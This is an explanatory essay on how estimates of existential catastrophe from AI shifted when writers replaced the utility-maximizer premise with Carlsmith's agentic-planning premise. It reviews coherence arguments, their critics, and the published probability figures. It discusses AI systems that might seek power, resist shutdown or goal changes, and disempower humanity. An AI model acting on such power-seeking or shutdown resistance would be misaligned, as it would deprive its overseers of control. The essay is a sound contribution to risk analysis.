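# How estimates of AI catastrophe changed when the premise about AI goals was weakened

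## What it means to weaken the premise about AI goals

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value humanity's future could have. Human extinction would be one example, and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of the world to AI systems may be another. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed the concern in the 2000s and 2010s, and several researchers have since estimated the probability of such a catastrophe. They have focused mostly on misaligned systems, whose objectives lead them to behave in ways their designers did not intend.

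Early versions of the argument often treated a dangerous AI system as something that maximizes a utility function. Later versions assume less. The most detailed of them, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, assumes only that the systems in question make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Comparing the probabilities that people reached from these two premises requires knowing what each one means, because the difference between them is not simply that one is weaker.

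The published figures are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody can read it off a table of past cases, because there are none, and two careful people may hold different credences on the same evidence. Many of the figures are also conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true, and P(B | A) is the usual notation for the probability of B given A. The two kinds of number fit together by multiplication:

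P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 that developers will build a certain kind of AI system by some date, and 0.2 that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe if developers build them. Her probability that both happen is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so a reader who took the 0.2 for her overall estimate would overstate it by a factor of 2.5. The 0.08 covers only this route to existential catastrophe and leaves out pandemics, wars and other kinds of AI failure. Carlsmith's report has the same structure. Each premise after the first is followed by a vertical bar and the earlier premises it takes as given.

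### Utility functions and the coherence argument

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Only the relative sizes matter; doubling every number leaves every choice as it was. Where outcomes are uncertain, an agent can weight each utility by its probability and add up the results. For an option X with possible outcomes o, this gives the expected utility:

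EU(X) = Σ p(o in X) × u(o)

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a philosopher's book, defends expected utility theory, which holds that an agent prefers X at least as much as Y exactly when the expected utility of X, EU(X), is at least as great as EU(Y). Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives a trading example. An agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and toss a coin, then give the agent an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth only 1, so an agent that maximizes expected utility trades.

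The utility-maximizer premise is that advanced AI systems will act to maximize the expected value of some fixed utility function. No programmer needs to have written the function down. The usual support for the premise is the coherence argument, which starts from agents with inconsistent preferences. Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. In the broader version of the argument, an agent whose choices violate certain axioms is open to some loss of this kind, a loss by its own standards with nothing gained in return. Sufficiently capable agents, on this argument, will avoid being open to such losses, so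 they will satisfy the axioms and observers can represent them as maximizing expected utility.

An agent with incoherent preferences can lose money even if it foresees every trade. Gustafsson grants that foresight can let the agent escape the simple money pump, but describes another pump that works despite it. The agent starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can first pay a small sum to keep A for good. If it declines, it may switch to B, and if it declines again, it may switch to C. The agent foresees that it would take C over A at the last step, so it treats the middle step as a choice between B and C, and would take B. It therefore treats the first step as a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B. It prefers to pay, even though it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

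Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that a machine much more intelligent than people might still look coherent to them, because they could not spot its lapses. Writers who accepted the conclusion generally went on to argue that a maximizer of this kind would probably acquire resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals, which is why the conclusion matters for safety.

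### What the critics dispute

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that a capable system can be described as a maximizer but denied that this description is informative. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives a construction that works for any policy, where a policy is a complete rule for what a system does after each possible history of events. It assigns a utility of 1 to taking action a after history h if the policy would take that action, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets 1 at every step and any other policy gets less, so the system perfectly maximizes this function whatever it does. The same is true of a thermostat or a program that prints the same letter forever, and nobody expects either of them to seize resources.

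In that post, Shah argued only against the claim that intelligence alone shows a system to be goal-directed, not against the separate claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. In response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that coherence and goal-directedness are still connected. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written for the research group AI Impacts, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments imply a tendency towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a tendency may well be real, but a forecaster must assign it a probability, whereas the original argument appeared to offer a mathematical result.

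In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the mathematical results that AI safety writers had cited and found none that establishes the first step of the argument. Under the best known, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one at least as much as the other. Transitivity rules out patterns like the pizza preferences. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse a preference between them. Continuity excludes options so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset them. The theorem does not involve sure losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book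 arguments also concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

Thornley thinks the argument fails at the assumption of Completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. Often it would not, and then she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such gaps violate Completeness, so an agent that has them is not an expected-utility maximizer.

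One can try to pump money from an agent with incomplete preferences by offering it two swaps. Suppose it holds A and has a preferential gap between A and B, and another between B and a slightly worse version of A. If it swaps A for B and then B for the worse version of A, it ends up with something it likes less than what it started with. But its preferences don't require the second swap, and it can adopt a policy of never choosing an option it strictly prefers less than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every pump of this type and never makes it act against a preference. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms presuppose Completeness, so they can't be used to show that an agent's preferences must be complete. His conclusions are also about what rationality requires of an agent, and it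 takes a further step to predict what future machines will do.

In a long comment on Thornley's post, one reader called his definition of a coherence theorem odd and denied that writers had been making a serious mistake, but granted that no theorem meets the definition. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the underlying claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general. Thornley and the commenter agreed on the point most relevant to AI risk, which is that the case for it cannot rest on coherence results alone and needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals. The commenter thought plausible arguments of that kind exist.

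Shah can represent any behaviour as maximizing a utility function, while Thornley describes agents that cannot be represented that way. The two claims are compatible because their utility functions are about different things. Shah starts from a complete record of what a policy would do and lets utility depend on whole histories, including actions. Thornley starts from preferences among options, including how the agent would respond if one option became a dollar better.

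Gustafsson considers a version of Shah's manoeuvre, in which an agent escapes exploitation by treating "A when I could have kept A for free" as a separate outcome from A. He blocks it with a rule that two outcomes count as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. The rule lets expected utility theory rule out some behaviour again, but it is a claim about what rationality requires, and a machine might not comply. If any distinction between outcomes is allowed, the utility-maximizer premise is true of everything and predicts nothing. A stricter reading makes a substantial claim about how AI systems will rank states of the world. The theorems do not establish that claim, so it needs other support, for instance from how developers train systems and what customers will pay for.

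Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted the picture of a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that studies of superintelligence had typically treated AI as a mind inside a utility-directed agent, an abstraction that theorists first devised as an idealized model of human decision makers. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that perform tasks, including developing further systems. He gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. Agents are one class of product in this picture. A trivial agent can meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and a system composed of rational agents need not itself maximize a utility function.

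Drexler still saw dangers in such a world, including services that help people build hazardous agents, and he left the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour to further study. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. That verdict should carry less weight because he was assessing his own forecast. The objection requires only that great capability could arrive without any single system that ranks and pursues states of the whole world.

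### Carlsmith's planning premise

Carlsmith cites Shah and Drexler among the critics he wanted to answer. He tried to avoid relying on models of utility maximization and used agentic planning instead. He defines this as a system that "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and bases those plans on models of the world. The planning premise is the assumption that advanced AI systems plan in this way.

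Carlsmith's main example of planning is a familiar kind of human thought, such as planning and then taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. He divides it into two parts. The planner has a model of how its possible actions would cause different outcomes, and it selects actions whose modelled outcomes rate highly by some criteria, which may be complicated. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove looks more like a reflex than a plan, although Carlsmith warns that the line blurs quickly, since all complex thought consists of simple steps. He doesn't require a particular algorithm or form of representation. A system counts if it fits the two-part description closely enough to justify using that description to predict its behaviour, as people do with one another.

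In much of the definition, Carlsmith lists things he does not assume. The planner need not have an explicitly represented objective function, and "maximizing expected utility" need not be a helpful description of it. Its objectives may be complicated or short-term, and they may change with circumstances. It may plan only some of the time, and it may have objectives only while working on a task someone has given it.

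He is equally permissive about how the planner works and how much it can do. It need not modify itself or keep learning after training. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and so may one that plans only how to allocate its own computing effort. Observers may find it hard to tell whether a system is planning at all. Many interacting parts may also form a planner even if none of them plans individually. This responds to Drexler, because a network of bounded services could then meet the definition if the network as a whole plans.

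The premise still excludes many systems. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill bring about certain outcomes fairly reliably, but they aren't agentic planners because they don't use a model of the world to choose actions for the sake of those outcomes. Carlsmith says he stresses planning partly for this reason, since people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to hold a temperature but are much less tempted to say that it plans to. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner either, unless it chooses its output because the output promotes some objective of its own. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a board game or video game and uses it to choose moves, does qualify, as do its relatives AlphaZero and AlphaGo.

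Planning is one of three conditions. The second is strategic awareness, which means the system makes its plans using models that represent with reasonable accuracy what would result from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the models could be used to answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power", or what would happen if the system tried to stop people switching it off. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go. The third condition is advanced capability, which means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, that give considerable power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith calls a system that meets all three conditions an APS system, for advanced, planning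 and strategically aware.

Carlsmith considers muddled thinking about abstractions like these one of the most likely ways arguments like his might mislead. He still uses them because he thinks the case for expecting AI systems to seek power is strongest when it rests on planning in pursuit of objectives. Others have suggested that the arguments for AI risk drifted as their proponents gave up earlier assumptions. Carlsmith sees some drift in places but thinks the basic argument has stayed fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic, they might have default incentives to disempower people.

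### Two senses of "weaker"

Calling the planning premise weaker may mean that more systems satisfy it. A system with short-lived objectives and gaps in its preferences can be an agentic planner, but it can't be a maximizer of one fixed utility function over states of the world. "Weaker" may also mean that less follows from the premise. A maximizer of that strict kind would make consistent trade-offs across every situation it meets, and it would have a standing reason to protect its goals, since a successor with other goals would usually do worse by its present ones. If we know only that a system is an agentic planner, we can infer that it sometimes selects actions that rank highly according to its model, but not whether it cares about what happens in the future. To conclude that it would seek power, we have to add the assumptions that it has strategic awareness and an objective that more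 power would help it achieve.

In the simplest case, the two senses of weakening go together. If every maximizer is a planner but some planners are not maximizers, then anything true of all planners is true of all maximizers, but some conclusions about maximizers will not hold for all planners. This is roughly the situation when the utility-maximizer premise is read strictly. The match is inexact because the premise concerns what a system does, while Carlsmith's definition concerns how it chooses. A vast table of prepared responses could in principle behave like a maximizer without planning anything. Carlsmith's definition would probably still cover most such cases, because it allows for systems that come close enough to planning for the purpose of prediction.

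If every system maximizes some utility function, as Shah argues, the old premise admits every system and supports no inferences. The planning premise is then the stronger of the two, because it admits fewer systems and supports more inferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts a general form of Shah's point, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence because some utility function ranks that history above all others. The table sets this reading beside Carlsmith's definitions. Carlsmith's verdicts date from 2021 and concern the systems of that time.

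| System | Maximizes some utility function (Shah's construction) | Agentic planning (Carlsmith) | Strategic awareness (Carlsmith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person planning a trip | Yes | Yes, the paradigm case | Yes, the human standard |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-driving cars | Yes | Yes for some, as he understood them | Probably not |
| AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft | Yes | Open question | Not classified |
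| A language model like GPT-3 | Yes | Its outputs do not settle it | Only if it used broad enough models in planning |
| A thermostat | Yes | No | No |

A definition of goals that every system meets cannot separate the dangerous systems from the harmless ones. When early authors wrote about utility maximizers, they meant something much stricter, close to a single agent with stable preferences about the whole world. Carlsmith's definition requires less than that.

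He still requires strategic awareness and advanced capability, which rules out AlphaGo, even though it plans, and would rule out a brilliant theorem-prover with no model of the people who run it. The class of APS systems is therefore narrower than the class of planners, though its requirements about goals are looser than those for strict maximizers. For the forecaster with the invented numbers, the weaker premise about goals covers more systems, which raises the 0.4, her credence that developers will build systems of the relevant kind. It also supports fewer inferences, which lowers the 0.2, her credence in catastrophe if they do. The definitions alone do not determine whether the product, 0.08, rises or falls.

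## Estimates by people who held or dropped the utility-maximizer premise

Hardly anyone gave one estimate while accepting the utility-maximizer premise and another after dropping it, which would be the best evidence on whether weakening the premise changed people's credences. Most estimates published before April 2021, when Carlsmith made a draft of his report public, are single numbers from people who didn't say what kind of goals they assumed AI would have. The writers most closely associated with the utility-maximizer premise published almost no numbers.

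### Figures published before Carlsmith's report

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known book-length version of the early argument. As Carlsmith describes it, the book argues that superintelligent AI will come eventually and may come suddenly. A system that arrived suddenly would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, would be hard to align, and would seek power if misaligned. Bostrom gives no probability for any of these steps or for the overall conclusion, even though one chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists a figure from Bostrom of probably 25% or more, but it dates from 2002 and covers existential disasters of every kind.

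Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much to develop the early argument. Aird's list of AI estimates, last updated in May 2020, includes none from him. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, last revised in December 2023, includes his 2022 estimate that the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) killing literally everyone is close to 1. That is the nearest thing to a figure from a committed defender of the utility-maximizer premise, and it came a year after Carlsmith's draft. In 2020, Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, estimated a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, but neither compilation records what he assumed about AI goals.

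80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, in 2017 put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Severe catastrophes include ones from which humanity would recover, so the range for existential catastrophe alone should be somewhat lower.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the most widely quoted early estimate, about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, out of a total existential risk of about one in six. He warned that his numbers were meant to show only the right order of magnitude. That year he also gave a 20% chance that humanity would not survive in control of its own future if something more intelligent than humans appears this century. If both figures concern the same catastrophe, they imply a probability of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 that such AI will appear.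 Garfinkel, whose own figures come below, believed that Ord had reached the 10% by weighing several views, so it can't be used as the estimate of someone who simply accepts the maximizer premise.

In the November 2025 podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord said that language models were not agents at first but later began to pursue goals, and even to scheme, as a result of reinforcement learning. That would be a reason to revise an estimate even if one's premise about goals had not changed. AI Impacts listed the 10% as his most recent public figure as of December 2023.

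Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. Machine learning researchers surveyed for a 2017 paper also gave a median of 5%, but for an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence, with no date specified. Neither question specified what sort of goals the AI would have. Individual estimates from 2020 alone differ by a factor of a thousand, from Shlegeris's 50% to the 0.05% given by James Fodor, who was replying to Ord and considered only one route to catastrophe. Aird warns that such estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people making them had talked at length and seen each other's numbers.

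### Garfinkel's tenfold drop

The largest reported change in one person's estimate is that of Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a 2018 conference talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel described a standard disaster scenario, found in Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others, in which one AI system's abilities jump far beyond those of any other system or person. Researchers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues single-handedly in ways they never intended. In the stock example, a factory owner enters "maximize paperclip production" and the machine turns the world's resources into paperclips.

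Garfinkel doubted several parts of this. It wasn't clear to him why anyone should expect the jump. The scenario also reverses the usual order of machine learning, where researchers first specify a goal or a source of feedback and the system becomes more capable under its influence. And it relies on human preferences being too subtle to state, although researchers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to specify those behaviours precisely. He didn't regard his doubts as decisive, and he still thought AI safety was a better choice than most areas of work.

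Two years later, Garfinkel appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* and then took written questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. There he put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. A reader recalled that he had described a drop of "an order of magnitude" on the podcast, and inferred that he had started somewhere between 1% and 10%. The reader proposed a rule of thumb of about 10% for people whom the classic arguments convince, and about 1% for people who reject those specific arguments but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found those numbers reasonable and noted that they were roughly his own credences. He added that the classic arguments might support a figure well above 10%, depending on what counts as accepting them.

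Garfinkel's estimate fell about tenfold because he lost confidence in the old arguments, but he doubted several parts of them besides the premise about goals, and his doubt about a sudden jump in capability may have mattered most. A system that merely plans could be very dangerous if it became far more capable than everyone else within a week, and a strict maximizer might be containable if it developed slowly alongside rivals of similar ability. The tenfold drop is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much the change in the goals premise lowered his estimate, assuming his other doubts didn't raise it.

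*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives a later estimate by Garfinkel of 0.4% for Carlsmith's question, the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. This falls within Garfinkel's 2020 range, but it covers a period about fifty years shorter, so the overlap doesn't show that his view stayed the same.

In the 2018 talk, he had also asked his audience to watch for "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. He thought this might indicate motivated reasoning, though his own estimate changed when his reasons did.

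### Shah's 10%

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, rejected the maximizer premise in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded that August. He guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI systems would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", which leaves about a 10% chance that they would. He was assuming no additional intervention from longtermists, people who give priority to the long-run future.

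Shah's objection was about how training works. In reinforcement learning, a system receives reward for some behaviours and not others, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts it step by step towards those that earn more. He thought this usually produced a collection of heuristics that had gone along with high reward in training. Such a system follows its heuristics without working out which action would bring the most reward. He expected this to remain true of AGI, so that nobody could cleanly divide a system into an objective and an intelligence that pursues it.

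Shah did expect some kind of planning. If AGI came from roughly current techniques within two decades, he thought there was about a 70% chance it would be a "mesa optimizer", a system that training produces and that itself searches for good options. His example was a search for programs that play tic-tac-toe. The search first finds rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square when it is free. Eventually it may find a program that does its own optimizing, by playing out every possible continuation and picking a move that can't lose. Shah compared future systems to humans, who optimize in this loose way and change their goals fairly often. Carlsmith later made a similar assumption.

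Asked why AI would be safer if it didn't maximize a utility function, Shah said he didn't know that it would be. The possibility mostly reduced his confidence in the existing arguments for AI risk. He agreed with an interviewer that a human with enormous power could be dangerous without maximizing any utility function. He ranked this last among his reasons for optimism and ranked the gradual development of AI first, because it would give researchers time to notice failures and fix them. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, likewise attributes his optimism largely to gradual development and to his trust that researchers would correct problems.

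Shah would put the chance of doom at around 70% or more if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, though he trusted that number even less than his others. If he gave such a jump a 5% probability (an invented figure), it would add 3.5 percentage points to his overall estimate (0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035). Aird records that in 2020 Shah put the chance of existential catastrophe through adversarial optimization at about 5%, and thinks Shah raised it to about 9% that year after becoming more pessimistic about sudden-jump scenarios. Shah did not say how much his view of utility maximizers raised or lowered his estimates.

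Shah and a colleague disagreed about whether that view was good or bad news for safety. In an exchange reproduced beneath *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the colleague argued that a mishmash of heuristics makes a system's goals harder to inspect or replace, which sounds worse for safety. Shah replied that the classic arguments also need the claim that the agents people build are optimizing some objective function, and that his point weakened this claim. A system might look like a maximizer of something simple in training but do only some of what a real maximizer would do in a new setting.

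Shah asked readers not to take the 90% too seriously. He said he might have answered 80% or 95% at another time of day, but probably not 70% or 99%. He also expected to agree more with the philosopher Will MacAskill, whose estimate was far from his, than with a random safety researcher who also said 90%. Bergal had called 90% unusually high for the field. The evidence given when a reader asked was an impression from conversations, largely with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were worried about AI.

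AI Impacts lists one later estimate from Shah. In 2021, he put the chance of extinction at 33% to 70% if nobody tries to address the problems with AI. That assumption is much more extreme than the one behind the 10% estimate, so the higher range isn't evidence that he had become more worried.

### Christiano, Ngo and Grace

In 2019, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, estimated for AI Impacts that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. This is different from a 10% chance of catastrophe, because a 20% chance of failure would give the same figure if a failure destroyed half of the future's value on average. Aird quotes Christiano's caveat that he "made up" the number and would give different ones if asked again.

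Shah explained Christiano's relative optimism in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that MIRI's researchers seemed to feel they had very strong arguments, while Christiano found the same arguments plausible but not extremely strong evidence, and that this greater uncertainty left Christiano much more hopeful. This explanation doesn't single out utility maximization. Garfinkel's talk cites Christiano among the writers who doubted sudden jumps. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that Christiano later guessed there was a 20% probability that most humans die. That is twice the 2019 figure, but it describes a different outcome.

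Richard Ngo restated the case for concern in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) without relying on expected utility maximization. A figure from him would help show whether the weaker premise came with a lower estimate of catastrophe, but AI Impacts has no entry for him.

In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, published a list of counterarguments to the usual case for AI risk, some of them about whether advanced systems will have goals of the dangerous kind. That year she put the chance of AI destroying the world at 7%. In 2023 she gave a 19% chance of a bad future brought about because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour. A future can be bad without the world being destroyed, which may account for some of the increase. Still, her example shows that someone can publicly raise objections about goals and give an estimate above Ord's.

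### The 2021 survey of researchers

Soon after Carlsmith's draft appeared, Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticised its estimate as too low in a forum discussion, and the exchange prompted him to run a survey. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reports what 44 people answered between 3 and 26 May, out of roughly 117 who received it. They worked on long-term AI risk at places including MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been:

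- because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%);
- because AI systems did not do or optimize "what the people deploying them wanted/intended" (median 30%, mean about 40%).

The second question covers both systems that optimize and systems that merely act, so a defender of either premise could answer it. Neither question specifies a date. A few of the respondents who explained their answers mentioned goals. The respondent with the highest pair of estimates, 98% and 96%, imagined "empty optimizers producing paperclips". Another, who answered 50% to both questions, expected AI to behave like a human with an obsessive interest in one subject, and said it would not behave like an optimized function. The 50% answers don't isolate the risk from planners, however, because the dangers this respondent described were mostly about what people would do with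 the technology.

Respondents could also interpret the questions differently. One gave 50% for the second question but thought 15% might be right on its most plausible narrow reading. Another pointed out that a wonderful future could still be drastically worse than the best one available.

Any survey of this group, however well worded, would have a selection problem, because people who think an AI catastrophe likely have more reason to work on preventing one. Their median estimate therefore partly reflects who joined the field. About 73 of the recipients didn't answer and 44 did, so the median of everyone invited could have been quite different. Bensinger warned that respondents who read the forum discussion might have anchored on it, and that some might have adjusted their answers knowing that he thought the risk high. MIRI staff don't seem to have been heavily overrepresented, since they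 were about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% in answer to something like his first question. Of the 19 respondents who roughly fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. He took this partly as a sign that the field had shifted and partly as a reason to doubt his original claim.

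A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that the answers were so much higher than in earlier surveys of partly similar groups. The commenter suspected that people with high estimates were over-represented or that something about the survey had encouraged high answers. Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had surveyed a related set of researchers in August 2020 to learn which scenarios they found most likely, and 75 of 135 replied. An answer could help divide a risk estimate between maximizers and other dangers, but it can't provide the total risk estimate.

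### Which figures can be compared

The table sets the main figures side by side. "Not separated" means that the estimate isn't tied to one premise about goals.

| Person | Date | Event | Premise about goals | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | Catastrophe from superintelligence | One powerful agent with a fixed final goal | None given |
| 80,000 Hours | 2017 | Severe or existential catastrophe within 100 years | Not separated | 1–10% |
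| Garfinkel | Before his doubts | Existential catastrophe from AI | Accepted the classic arguments to some degree | 1–10%, as a reader inferred |
| Garfinkel | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI in the next century | Doubted the classic arguments | 0.1–1% |
| Garfinkel | Later | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Planning | 0.4% |
| Shah | 2019 | Extinction through AI optimizing against humans, with no added longtermist effort | Rejected maximizers, expected looser optimizers | About 10% |
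| Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by the same route | No change reported | About 5%, then about 9% |
| Christiano | 2019 | Expected value lost through failure to align AI | Not separated | About 10% |
| Christiano | Later | Most humans die | Not separated | 20% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | Several views weighed, in Garfinkel's opinion | About 10% |
| Ngo | 2020 | No estimate listed | Did not rely on maximizers | None listed |
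| Grace | 2022 | AI destroys the world | Disputed the usual claims about goals | 7% |
| Grace | 2023 | Bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour | Agents with bad goals | 19% |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | AGI kills everyone | Close to a strict maximizer | Near 100% |
| Bensinger's respondents | 2021 | Future drastically worse than it could have been, two causes | Not asked | Medians 20% and 30% |

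Most of these estimates can't be compared directly. Christiano's 2019 figure measures lost value, while his later one is a probability of mass death. Shah's 2019 figure counts only extinction and assumes no extra effort at prevention. The survey, Grace's two figures and Yudkowsky's have no stated end date, while Garfinkel's 0.4% covers only the period to 2070. All the estimates except Garfinkel's 0.4% and Christiano's 20% definitely predate 2024, so they reflect what people thought before the latest systems existed.

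A total for "AI risk" may also include dangers that have nothing to do with misaligned goals. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whose breakdown AI Impacts reproduces, added up scenarios to reach 25.2%. Of that, 14 percentage points came from a rogue AI system. The rest came from people seizing power with AI and from futures where AI is broadly aligned but animals or digital minds are abused. Someone who dropped the maximizer premise entirely would have no reason to change the estimates for those other scenarios.

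Ord's 10% and Garfinkel's 0.1% to 1% are the closest match, since both concern an existential catastrophe from AI over about a century and both date from 2020. Garfinkel said the 10% was the only one of Ord's risk estimates he meaningfully disagreed with. The two estimates differ by at least a factor of ten, about as much as Garfinkel said his own credence had dropped. But Garfinkel was invited onto a podcast to discuss the classic arguments because he had become known for questioning them. Researchers who had the same doubts but didn't change their estimates had less to announce, so they are much less likely to appear in a table like this one.

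## The six-premise calculation and where planning enters it

Carlsmith gave a credence to each of six premises and multiplied the credences, whereas most earlier forecasters had given a single number. He set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true. The table lists shortened versions of the premises with his credences from April 2021. Each credence is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

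| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
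| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

As a single line, the calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith puts the result at about 5%. He says he is "aiming to avoid reliance on models of 'utility function maximization' and related concepts", and none of the six premises mentions maximization. The argument also doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, a self-improving AI system, or a single system coming to rule the world. Garfinkel and Shah both attached a lot of importance to sudden jumps, so a reader who shares their doubts about such jumps could still accept all six premises.

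### Whether people will build planners

Planning enters the argument in premise 1, through the definition of an APS system as a highly capable system that plans in pursuit of objectives, using models that represent the effects of gaining power. But the forecasts behind Carlsmith's 65% for this premise are mostly about capability. Ajeya Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy gave a probability above 65% that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 54% for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a median above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. The same experts gave only 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by then, and Carlsmith thought such inconsistent answers deserved little weight. He could imagine going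 somewhat below 65%, but a figure under 10% seemed oddly confident to him.

He also set the capability threshold low enough that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in large numbers. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but it should also lower a forecaster's credence in the later premises, because weaker systems are less likely to overpower anyone.

Premise 2 is that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems once they could. Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material for them, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, there could be incentives to build planners even if nobody particularly wanted the planning.

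His main reason for the 80% is that planning is useful. Running a scientific experiment or selling a new product means choosing actions by their likely results, often with few chances to learn by trial and error. A system that couldn't do this would be of limited use. Current methods might also lead developers to build planners, because many tasks offer little training data and the best way to automate them may be to train a general planner and adapt it to each one. Planning could also emerge unintentionally, for example in a system trained only to predict text.

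*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise relies on what people will want. It leaves open whether a sufficiently capable system must be agentic, but says people will likely choose to build increasingly agentic ones.

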